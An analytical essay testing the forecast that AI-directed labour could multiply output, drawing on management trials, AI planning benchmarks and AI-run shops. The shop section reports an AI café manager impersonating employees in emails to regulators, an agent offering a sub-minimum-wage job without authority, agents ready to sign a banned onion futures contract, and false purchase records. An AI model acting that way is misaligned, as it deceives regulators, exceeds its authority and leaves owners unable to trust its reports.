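Within a year, TFP in the treatment plants had risen by 17 per cent relative to the control group, and output by 9.4 per cent. Defects fell by nearly half, so the plants scrapped less cloth. Looms were also idle less, because workers maintained them regularly and managers tracked breakdowns. TFP rose by more than output because the plants also held less stock and needed fewer people to mend cloth.

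J-PAL reports that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. PEDL puts the cost of the consulting at about $250,000 per firm, so the firms would have recovered the cost within a year if they had paid for it themselves.

The 9.4 per cent is arguably more relevant than the 17 to a forecast of physical output, because it is the extra cloth that the plants produced. The rest of the productivity gain consisted of savings, which raise output only if the spare workers and materials are used for something else.

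The gain was also modest compared with the productivity gap between India and the United States. J-PAL puts India's TFP at about 40 per cent of the American level. A plant that started at that level and raised its TFP by 17 per cent would close only about a sixth of the gap, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### What remained in 2017

People at the consultancy where two of the researchers had once worked generally believed that such improvements last about three years. In January 2017, the researchers returned to all 17 firms with the same consultants. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the treatment plants now used 46 per cent of the practices, down from 60 per cent but well above the original 25 per cent. The control plants had fallen from 40 per cent to 32 per cent. Adjusted for each plant's starting level, the difference between the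 groups was about 20 percentage points, almost the same as in 2011.

Fourteen of the 38 practices survived in every plant that had adopted them. The most durable included recording defects by type, disposing of old stock and servicing looms before they broke, all of which had brought quick improvements. Plants were more likely to stop displaying written procedures on the wall and to drop routines that took up a manager's time every day, such as meetings about defects, though they mostly kept up daily checks on machine downtime.

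In the treatment plants, well over half of the abandoned practices lapsed because a new plant manager took over. Others lapsed because directors became too busy with finance, marketing or another family business. AI could help with both problems, because it could go through the defect records every morning at almost no cost and would still be there after the manager left.

The researchers had too little time in 2017 to measure output again from the firms' log books, so they counted looms per employee. Weavers spend much of their time dealing with malfunctioning looms, so one person can look after more looms if fewer break down. Relative to the control group, the treatment firms had about 16 per cent more looms and 23 per cent fewer employees. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, but the combined difference of 51 per cent more looms per employee is significant. Using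 a survey of 113 textile firms in the area, the researchers estimated that this corresponds to 35 per cent more output per worker.

This estimate is rough because it comes from 17 firms and assumes that looms per employee and output are related as they were in the wider survey. The treatment firms had also hired more consultants of their own and improved their marketing, so the gain may not come only from the original practices. The estimate doesn't show that each loom produced more cloth, since much of the change came from having fewer people per loom.

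The practices spread easily within firms but hardly at all between them. Directors copied them to plants the consultants hadn't worked in, and by 2017 those plants were as well managed as the others in the same firm. No control firm reported learning from a treated one. An AI adviser could help by offering the same practices to every firm at once.

### Cheaper consulting in Colombia

Few small firms could afford the consulting tested in India. *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting* (Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie, 2020) tested a cheaper version with makers of car parts in Colombia. Some firms received individual consulting, which cost $28,950 per firm, and others shared consultants in small groups, which cost $10,500 per firm, according to the Innovation Growth Lab.

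In Colombia, individual and group consulting both increased firms' use of good practices by 8 to 10 percentage points, less than half the effect in India. Firms that received group consulting grew significantly over the next three years, while the effects of individual consulting were smaller and not statistically significant. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group Consulting Produces Lasting Economic Gains for Auto Parts Firms in Colombia* reports that the benefits of group consulting lasted ten years.

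The difference between the two versions could be due to chance. Or owners in a group may have learned from each other, or worked harder because their peers could see how they were doing. If so, an AI that advised each owner privately would miss part of the benefit.

### A retracted study of Italy

Until December 2026, one of the most cited pieces of evidence for lasting gains was *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019). It examined a US programme that took Italian managers to American firms for training in the 1950s, and claimed that their firms performed better for at least 15 years than firms that had missed out because of a budget cut. An earlier version of the paper put the rise in productivity at 15 per cent after one year and 31 per cent after ten.

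The *American Economic Review* retracted the paper on 1 December 2026. A font specialist hired by the journal had concluded that nine of ten images of supposed 1950s documents contained digital-era text, according to the Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor's article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026). Giorcelli contests the retraction.

The comparison is valid only if the budget cut limited the programme to five provinces. Cantoni (2026), in a comment of the same title, found no sign that it did and could not locate the records of the participating firms. Ansell (2026) explains in *Performing the Social Sciences* that Cantoni also thinks about 360 managers took part, rather than the 1,275 in the paper.

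The Italian study therefore can't support any estimate of what better management achieves. Its retraction also slightly weakens the Indian evidence, because Bloom and colleagues had noted that the Italian figures closely matched their own.

The evidence from American wartime training also needs to be treated with caution. Between 1940 and 1945, the US government's Training Within Industry programme trained managers at firms involved in war production. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) studied all 11,575 firms that applied and reported long-lasting gains in performance. The retraction concerns only the Italian paper, but Giorcelli worked on both papers, and Retraction Watch's *More papers by UCLA economist under question after AER retraction* (2026) reports that a second journal is examining Giorcelli's work. For now, the evidence that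 gains last comes mainly from the small trials in India and Colombia.

### How much one manager matters

Consultants change a firm's routines, but output may also depend on who is in charge. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) compared how much workers at a large service company produced under different supervisors. Replacing a supervisor from the bottom tenth with one from the top tenth raised a team's output by at least 11 per cent, more than adding one worker to a team of nine. An earlier version of the paper concluded that supervisors mainly taught skills that workers kept. This is encouraging for AI direction, since AI could teach workers too.

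Researchers can also test the effect of managers by checking whether output changes when one moves to a new site. *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, 2022) followed managers who rotated between offices of Italy's social security agency. A manager one standard deviation better than another raised an office's productivity by 10 per cent. At that rate, an office would be about a quarter more productive under a manager at the 90th percentile than under one at the 10th. However, most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a better manager took over, which is not a skill AI could pass on.

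Both comparisons start from a poor manager. Replacing an average manager with one at the 90th percentile would raise output by about half as much, or roughly 6 per cent in the service company and 13 per cent in the Italian offices.

A firm can also transfer its whole set of methods to a new site. Bloom, Hartley and colleagues (2025) found in *Management and Firm Dynamism* that better-managed firms improve the performance of the plants they acquire. Unlike a consultant or an AI adviser, the new owner can impose changes.

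### Why firms don't adopt practices that pay

If better management pays for itself in a year, it is surprising that the Indian firms hadn't already improved. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the main reason was lack of information. Directors often hadn't heard of less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. They knew about common ones, such as measuring defects, but didn't believe these would raise profits.

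AI could cheaply tell every owner which practices exist, but persuading owners to adopt them is harder. The control plants received only a diagnosis and recommendations from a leading consultancy, and their use of the practices rose by 12 percentage points. In the treatment plants, where the consultants also helped on site, it rose by 35 points. If AI only gave advice, it might therefore raise adoption by about a third as much as the on-site consultants did. It could achieve more if it also kept the defect records, scheduled the maintenance and reminded people to do it, because that is closer to what the consultants did in the treatment plants.

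Family control is another barrier. Each of the Indian firms was run by a single family, so even a good firm could expand only as far as family members had time to manage it. In 2017, one firm was closing because its owner had died without a close male relative to take over. AI could let a family supervise more plants without hiring outsiders, but it couldn't make the family sell to a better owner or promote a talented employee over a relative.

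Weak competition allowed badly managed firms to survive. *Management as a Technology?* (2016), which covers more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries, links stronger competition to better management. It also treats management as a kind of capital, and estimates that management wears out faster than machines and costs more to change. AI might reduce the cost of changing it, and could put more pressure on owners who face little competition if it helped their rivals first.

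Some improvements fail because they hurt the people who have to carry them out. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) gave football makers in Pakistan a new cutting tool that wasted less material. After 15 months, few firms were using it. The cutters earned a fixed sum per piece, so they gained nothing from saving material and lost money while the tool slowed them down. Some cutters misled the owners about the tool's value. Adoption rose when the researchers offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's wages if they showed the owner they could use the new technology.

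In this case the owners already had the tool, so more advice about cutting would not have helped much. An AI that measured waste directly could have shown them that the cutters were wrong. But the owners would still have had to change how they paid the cutters, and workers who distrusted the AI could have found other ways to resist.

### From 17 per cent to a factor of three

The table sets the measured gains beside Forethought's factor.

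| Change | What it affects | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting in Indian weaving plants | Output in the first year | 1.09 |
| Consulting in Indian weaving plants | TFP in the first year | 1.17 |
| Consulting in Indian weaving plants | Estimated output per worker in 2017 | 1.35 |
| Supervisor in the top tenth instead of the bottom tenth | Team output in a service company | At least 1.11 |
| Manager one SD better | Productivity of an Italian public office | 1.10 |
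| AI brings the average firm close to the best | Physical output, in Forethought's estimate | About 3 |

A firm would need about seven successive gains of 17 per cent to triple its productivity. However, the Indian plants adopted only some of the 38 practices, and the control plants improved too, so the effect of adopting all of them could be much larger than 17 per cent. Between 2008 and 2011, the treatment plants gained 23 percentage points more than the control plants. If every practice were worth the same, going from 25 to 100 per cent would multiply TFP by:

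1.17^(75 ÷ 23) ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives a much larger figure with the results from 2017, when a difference of 20 points went with a 35 per cent gain in output per worker:

1.35^(75 ÷ 20) ≈ 3.1

This matches Forethought's factor of three, but it extrapolates a rough estimate to a difference almost four times as large as the one the researchers observed. The plants chose practices that were easy to introduce or seemed likely to bring quick returns, so the remaining ones are probably worth less. And if each worker simply looks after three times as many looms, the same workforce can't weave three times as much cloth until the country has three times as many looms.

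The gain also depends on how well a firm is managed to begin with. The Indian plants started out using only a quarter of the practices on the consultants' list, and nearly a fifth of their staff checked and mended cloth. An average American factory already uses many such practices, so it would probably gain less from the same consulting.

On the other hand, the consultants stayed only four months and kept to standard practices. They didn't redesign the cloth, find new customers or replan production every hour as orders changed. A very capable AI could attempt all of these and would not have to leave. But for output to triple, these further changes would have to raise it far more than the 38 practices did, and no experiment on human management has produced a gain that large.

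## Can AI run a firm better than its managers do?

AI can't yet run a whole firm better than human managers, although it beats people at some parts of the job. In tests, AI systems have managed stock more cheaply than student teams and designed experiments more efficiently than experts. But when a start-up put AI in charge of a shop and a café in 2026, both lost money for months.

A manager forecasts demand, plans production, allocates people and money, monitors the work, motivates staff, bargains with suppliers and customers, and takes responsibility when something goes wrong. Planning is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can simulate it and measure the results. The evidence on whether AI can motivate staff or take responsibility is limited to a few anecdotes.

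### Planning stock and experiments

The Beer Game is a classroom simulation of a supply chain. Players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery, each ordering from the next firm up the chain, and deliveries take weeks. They pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. Players tend to order too much when stock runs low and end up with more than they need.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) compared AI agents with teams totalling more than 100 Georgia Tech students. One AI setup, which used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model and some central coordination of demand and budgets, had costs 67 per cent lower than the students'. It was the best of several setups, and the students were not professional planners. The coordination may also have given the AI an advantage that had little to do with judgement. Still, better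 supply planning could raise output, because a factory that runs out of parts less often can keep its machines running for more of the day.

Directing research is a harder kind of planning, because nobody knows in advance what will work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. Each model or expert described an experiment, saw the result, and then chose the next experiment. A separate AI agent wrote all the code and ran the experiments on a single chip. That agent was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the results came mainly from the direction it was given.

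Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, and its margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

An AI production engineer would be in a similar position. It would have to instruct others to do the physical work and make the most of limited machine time. However, the 2.3 figure measures how quickly the director finds improvements. A factory whose engineer finds them 2.3 times as fast will improve sooner, but it won't produce 2.3 times as much.

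Factories are also harder to learn from. Each *TasteVal* task had a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop could be due to chance. A plant manager who tries a new layout may wait weeks for a result, and a late delivery or a sick welder can obscure it. The strongest experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

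Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' solutions for original ideas, and none contained a wholly new component. The better solutions mostly combined or adapted published methods. This limitation would matter less in an average factory, which could catch up with the best factories by using existing methods.

### Advising the owner

When AI only gives advice, the owner can add knowledge of the business and reject bad ideas. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested such advice with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. From May to November 2023, half of them could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp. The businesses included farms, food sellers and car washes, and 80 per cent of the owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts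 the Rest*.

The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. For example, a price cut might fill a half-empty car wash but wipe out the profit of a busy one, so an owner needs some skill to judge whether to make it.

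Here AI advice widened the gap between average firms and the best, which counts against the idea that AI would help average firms catch up. An AI that made the decisions itself would not depend on the owner's judgement, but it would need equally good judgement of its own.

A newer trial produced a much larger average gain, though the strongest firms again benefited most. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) gave 515 start-ups access to leading AI models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. Compared with the others, the firms that saw the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5 per cent less outside investment and about the same number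 of staff.

Both groups had the same AI, so the difference came from knowing where to use it. For example, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field-services start-up that rebuilt its dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection as a sequence of AI modules. Such changes fit Forethought's idea of better-run organisations more closely than a chatbot that helps one employee does.

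An established factory probably couldn't nearly double its revenue in the same way. Start-ups often earn little at first, so a few customers can multiply their revenue. One firm in the trial went from zero to $40,000 during the ten-week programme with only four paying customers. The revenue gains were also concentrated in the top tenth of firms. The 12 per cent rise in completed tasks may be a better guide to output, although it doesn't measure how valuable those tasks were.

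### Shops with an AI in charge

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that gives AI agents real businesses to run, have tested AI as a manager. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office. An AI agent called Claudius chose the stock, found suppliers and set prices, while people delivered the goods and filled the shelves. The shop lost money when Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius if it were entering the vending business.

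In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. The newer models were only part of the reason, because Claudius could now also see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before it ordered. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking the price and delivery time before it answered a request. Written routines had also raised productivity in the Indian weaving plants, under human managers.

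*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could run the office's vending machine much better than the AI did. Petersson has a commercial interest in this view, since Andon Labs now offers other companies an AI agent to run their business.

AI looks worse in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending business for a simulated year, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimated that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and the top models in Epoch AI's account had earned only a small fraction of that. The human figure isn't a real person's score, and the simulation may leave more room for good strategy than an office fridge with friendly customers does.

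Running a shop with employees has proved much harder. Andon Labs rented premises in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. By September 2026, only $60,000 was left and sales were far below the fees for using the AI model, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

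A reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers and little worth buying among the paperbacks, board games and soap dispensers. The reporter had to phone Luna from the counter to buy a soda called Olipop, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. The clerk could have completed the sale faster.

An AI agent called Mona managed a café in Stockholm. The café's starting fund of 300,000 kronor shrank to 18,486 in less than three months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of the money presumably went on setup, since that period began in March and the café opened in mid-April. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) put the café's sales by May at just over $5,700. The café still made no profit in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the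 café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the AI's fees equalled or exceeded the café's revenue on many days.

These losses don't prove that a person would have done better. New cafés often lose money, and Andon Labs didn't open a similar café with a human manager for comparison. The AI's fees would also matter less to a larger business. An agent that costs as much as a quiet café's daily takings might cost very little compared with a factory's wage bill. And both agents ran on weaker models than the best available in late 2026.

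### What the AI managers got wrong

The agents could do most of a manager's tasks one at a time. In *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, an Andon Labs founder suggests that the agent Luna can buy stock, set prices and find staff, but may lack "a strategic element" that would turn these into a profit.

Mona made some of its worst spending mistakes because it lacked information about the premises. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded, according to the Andon Labs account that Willison (2026) quotes. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Its hiring was more sensible. About 30 people applied to be the barista, some with doctorates, and Mona picked someone who had made coffee for four years.

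Camera monitoring has only partly worked. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He described his job as almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

Luna also failed to deal with problems it had identified. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna responded with warnings and extra training. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its records. Petersson thought a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. Carson called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but none of this shows whether people work harder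 for an AI.

Bargaining has been the clearest weakness. Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic then added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled. The new agent also approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI-run vending machine in their newsroom to give away all its stock. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses in these trials at more than $1,000.

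Anthropic suspects that the cause is training models to be helpful, which leads them to treat customers as a friend would. This tendency may be easier to correct than poor strategy. In a test before a conference in June 2026, a Fortune editor tried to win approval for a request with a forged letter on hotel paper, and the agent refused. But the agent lost track of orders when dozens arrived at once, and it recorded purchases it had not made. It finally ordered everything the night before the event.

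Changing the model can alter an AI's management style without fixing its planning. After Andon Labs switched Mona, its AI café manager, from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the barista noticed that it supervised much more closely. Mona now counted stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. But on the day a journalist visited, it had failed to order any buns, and most of the menu was unavailable.

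A firm also needs someone to be accountable for its decisions. Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree a contract on the future price of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids. Claudius also offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire.

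No court can fine or imprison an AI, so people still hold legal responsibility. Andon Labs itself employs the San Francisco shop's workers on guaranteed pay, and its staff reviewed Luna's recommendation before dismissing the employee who had been late. A factory could divide the work similarly, with an AI running daily operations and a person approving contracts and dismissals. The more decisions that person had to check, the less time the firm would save.

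### What cheap problem-solving would do to firms

AI could change how a firm works without taking over a manager's whole job. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models a firm as a group of workers who solve the problems they can and pass the rest to a more knowledgeable problem-solver. In the model, AI can serve as a worker or as the problem-solver.

Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a share *z* of all problems. The problem-solver spends a fraction *h* of a day on each question, so the number of workers one problem-solver can support is:

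n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

If workers can solve 60 per cent of problems and a manager needs a quarter of a day to answer each question, one manager can support ten workers. The table compares ways to organise these eleven people, assuming that the manager can solve 95 per cent of problems and that AI has enough computing power to answer every question.

| Arrangement | Problems solved per day |
|---|---|
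| Everyone works alone | 6.95 |
| Ten workers ask the manager | 9.5 |
| All eleven work and ask an AI that knows as much as the manager | 10.45 |
| All eleven work and ask an AI that can solve everything | 11 |

In the model, the manager raises output by 37 per cent compared with everyone working alone. Replacing the manager with an equally knowledgeable AI adds another 10 per cent, mainly because the manager can then do production work. Even a perfect AI adds only 16 per cent. In this kind of model, AI help could triple output only in firms that now leave about two-thirds of their problems unsolved. But the model assumes a fixed pace of work, so it leaves out any gains from an AI redesigning the work to get more done in a day.

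The predictions for firm size and productivity depend on how much the AI knows. Ide and Talamàs first consider an AI that can both do routine work and answer questions. If it knows about as much as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine work, and the more knowledgeable workers become problem-solvers. The remaining workers ask more questions, so each problem-solver can support fewer of them, and firms become smaller and less productive. If the AI knows as much as a manager, some managers move into routine work. They need less help than ordinary workers, so firms become larger and more productive.

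AI-directed labour is closer to another case in the model, in which AI can answer questions but can't do the routine work. In that case, the least knowledgeable workers gain the most, but the economy produces less than it would if AI could do both. Where the routine work is physical, AI would need robots to do it.

Kim and Koning found that start-ups built around AI have 25 per cent fewer employees and flatter structures, according to Buteau's summary in *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*. The model predicts smaller firms when AI is less capable. However, these start-ups may have chosen businesses that never needed many people.

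### Company accounts and national statistics

If AI makes firms much better run, their productivity should eventually rise, though it may fall first. McElheran, Yang and Kroff (2026), working with Erik Brynjolfsson, used Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found that American factories lost productivity soon after they adopted AI, while earlier adopters that survived grew faster in the longer run. Older factories lost the most, and about a third of their loss was linked to abandoning structured management practices, the kind of routines that score well in management surveys. These factories adopted AI before today's agents existed, so their experience may be a poor guide to the size of future gains.

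Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes ten off production for a year to rebuild its processes around AI. Output falls by about 10 per cent and the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity falls. The firm is building something valuable, but its accounts don't count the new processes as output. If the processes work, productivity later rises above its old level. The start-ups in the trial by Kim and colleagues showed gains within weeks, perhaps because young firms have fewer routines to rebuild.

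National statistics are harder to interpret, because we can't observe the same economy without AI. American output per hour fell in the first quarter of 2025, then grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate. AI is very unlikely to have improved management that much in six months. Productivity often swings from quarter to quarter because sales change faster than firms hire or dismiss people. Spending on data centres also raises measured output while construction lasts, whether or not firms use the AI for management.

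Even a real improvement would be hard to detect at first. If AI raised output by 15 per cent in jobs that account for a tenth of the economy, national output would rise by 1.5 per cent. Spread over three years, that would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. A tripling of output from better-run firms would be easy to detect, because even over ten years it would require growth of almost 12 per cent a year.

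## Can the separate gains be multiplied together?

Forethought's three factors multiply to twelve, rounded down to about ten, but multiplying them is valid only if no gain reduces the others. With today's equipment, they would raise output about sevenfold. If better management adds 70 per cent instead of tripling output, that falls to about fourfold. It could fall further because the factors overlap, few office workers may want manual jobs, and some industries already run day and night. It could also rise if AI directs people better than the best managers do today.

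### Better firms have better workers

A firm may be productive partly because it employs good workers. The productivity gap between firms then includes some of the gap between workers, and multiplying the two gaps counts that part twice. Suppose the bakers in a well-run bakery shape 120 loaves an hour and those in a badly run one shape 100. If AI brings all of them up to 130, the well-run bakery no longer has faster bakers. Multiplying the bakers' gain by the original gap between the bakeries would therefore count the difference in their speed twice.

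Bender, Bloom and colleagues (2018), in *Management Practices, Workforce Selection, and Productivity*, measured how closely management quality and worker ability are correlated. They matched management scores for medium-sized German manufacturers to their employees' earnings records. They estimated each worker's ability from the part of the worker's pay that stayed the same from one employer to the next.

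Bender and colleagues found that firms with management scores one standard deviation higher had about 30 per cent more sales per worker. Adjusting for employees' average ability removed about a quarter of this difference (on a logarithmic scale), and also adjusting for managers' ability and the share of graduates raised that to about half. Differences in people and pay accounted for 30 to 50 per cent of the link between management and total factor productivity.

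Only some of this is double counting. In the most detailed comparison, the ability of the top quarter of earners, whom the researchers treated as the managers, mattered more than that of the average employee. Managers' ability belongs in the factor for better-run organisations, because an AI manager would replace it. The average employee's ability does overlap with the factor for workers, and it accounted for 3 to 25 per cent of the link, depending on the other adjustments. Higher pay accounted for roughly another 15 per cent, some of which may also overlap if people work harder for firms that pay well.

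If a quarter of the whole gap between firms came from better workers, a firm factor of 3 would shrink to 3^0.75, or about 2.3, and a factor of 1.7 would shrink to about 1.5. These figures are rough because the German shares apply only to the part of productivity that is correlated with management scores. Past pay is also an imperfect measure of ability, so the true overlap could be larger.

In Forethought's defence, its figures for workers come from comparisons within firms, so most of the gap between workers is separate from the gap between firms. The overlapping part of the gains can also be included, as long as it is counted only once. Bender and colleagues estimated that a firm that joined the best-managed tenth would need about nine years of hiring and departures to match the workforce of the other firms in that tenth. AI could in principle bring the firm's existing workers to that level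 sooner by teaching them.

### Four times the labour, the same ovens

A bakery can't bake twice as much bread just because its bakers shape loaves twice as fast. At some point the loaves queue for the oven. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs behind it. A common one is:

output = management × equipment^0.4 × (workers × efficiency)^0.6

"Management" here means everything that lets a firm get more from the same people and machines. The exponents come from shares of income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts labour's share of income in the United States at about 60 per cent. In a competitive market, firms pay workers roughly what they add to output, so 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent.

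If equipment stays the same, doubling each worker's efficiency multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Doubling the number of workers multiplies it by 1.5 again. The two together give 2.3, where simple multiplication gives 4. The total then depends on the firm factor:

- With a firm factor of 3, output rises by 2.3 × 3, or about 7 times.
- With a firm factor of 1.7, it rises by 2.3 × 1.7, or about 3.9 times.

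The lower factor is the TFP advantage of a firm two standard deviations above average, based on Syverson's figures. If materials make up half of costs, that advantage grows to a factor of nearly 3, but only if suppliers such as mines and steelworks improve as much as the firms that buy from them.

The formula may also be too generous about how well extra labour can make up for missing equipment. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is 1 in the formula above and 0 if inputs work only in fixed proportions, like one driver per lorry. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite surveys of the research with a typical estimate of about 0.5, and newer studies that range from 0.4 to 0.7. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes:

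output = management ÷ (0.4 ÷ equipment + 0.6 ÷ labour)

Here 1 is today's level of each input. Quadrupling effective labour then multiplies output by 1.8 rather than 2.3, and the totals fall from 7 and 3.9 to about 5.5 and 3.1. Without better management or more equipment, no amount of labour could raise output to more than 2.5 times today's level.

The best reply is that many machines stand idle for much of the week. If the extra workers formed a night shift, doubling the workforce would double output. The total would then be about 9 with a firm factor of 3, and about 5 with a factor of 1.7. But some firms are more productive today because they run their machines for longer, so the firm factor may already include part of this gain. Firms could also build more equipment, but that takes time.

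### Are there enough office workers?

According to official surveys, roughly 35 million Americans work in construction, farming, repair, production, transport and warehouse jobs, and roughly 100 million work in management, the professions, sales and offices. Doubling the manual workforce would mean moving about a third of the second group into manual work. But that group includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, whose jobs AI can't fully do without a body. And if cooks, cleaners and carers count as manual workers, the workforce to be doubled is closer to 60 million.

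Moving all 100 million into manual work would make the manual workforce of 35 million nearly four times as large. Carl Shulman's more ambitious version, a factor of ten, therefore also requires today's manual workers to spend far less time looking and deciding.

So many people would change jobs only if AI displaced workers on a very large scale. Korinek and colleagues modelled the American economy up to 2030, including the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs in other occupations. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If that meant 20 million of the 100 million cognitive workers, and all of them took manual jobs, the manual workforce would grow by a little over half. If the amount of equipment stayed the same, output would rise by about 30 per cent.

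US adults, whom Korinek and colleagues also surveyed, expect much less. Their median answers implied a 4 per cent fall in cognitive employment by 2030. Four million extra manual workers would enlarge the manual workforce by about 11 per cent.

Forethought's estimate isn't tied to 2030, and it assumes AI that can do nearly all thinking work. There would then be plenty of people to hire, but they might not be willing, fit enough or as productive as existing workers. A 60-year-old lawyer, for example, might retire early rather than become a roofer. If newcomers produced 70 per cent as much as existing workers, doubling the headcount would raise effective labour to only 1.7 times its original level. AI instruction could help newcomers catch up, but the factor for more productive workers already includes some of that gain.

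The doubling is also harder to achieve in poor countries, where a larger share of people already do physical work and there are fewer office workers to move.

### Furnaces that never stop

Some equipment already runs day and night, so AI can't add shifts. A commenter on Forethought's post pointed out that this is typical of metal and chemical plants and mostly true of mines. If a furnace runs for 90 per cent of the year and stops for repairs the rest of the time, perfect maintenance could add at most 11 per cent to its hours. AI might also raise the yield of each batch, but giving workers better instructions can't make ore melt much faster.

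Factories that make finished goods have more slack. The commenter cited an estimate from OpenAI's o3 model that these factories run for about 100 hours a week. A week has 168 hours, so running non-stop would add at most about 70 per cent to their output. Faster assembly lines could add more, but the factories would then need more steel, plastic and chemicals from plants that are already close to their limits.

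The commenter thought a tenfold rise was infeasible for the same goods at current prices, but feasible if factories shifted to products such as robots. A robot needs much less material than a car, so a car factory that switched to robots could turn the same steel into far more value. People could keep their existing cars and let robots drive them, and they could share washing machines in laundrettes while factories made fewer appliances. Repair and maintenance also have more room to improve, since they use little new material.

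The meaning of "physical output" therefore matters. A switch to robots could greatly raise the value of everything the economy makes. But the output of houses, roads and cars could fall for a while because robot factories would compete for steel, and a family waiting for a new house wouldn't get it ten times sooner.

Forethought doubts that resources will limit the later expansion of robots. It argues that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently and improved mining. That record is reassuring over decades, but less so for a gain that depends on existing mines and furnaces, because the usual ways around a shortage require new equipment or new designs.

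### The slowest task limits the rest

Suppose a crew on a building site works six times as fast, but the concrete still takes four weeks to harden. The crew finishes each house only somewhat sooner. It can start another house while it waits, so it may still build many more houses a year. A shared crane is a more serious limit. If the crane already lifts all day, a faster crew has to wait for it, and starting another house doesn't help.

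Economists call tasks like the crane's "weak links". Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen to GDP if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all the others stayed the same:

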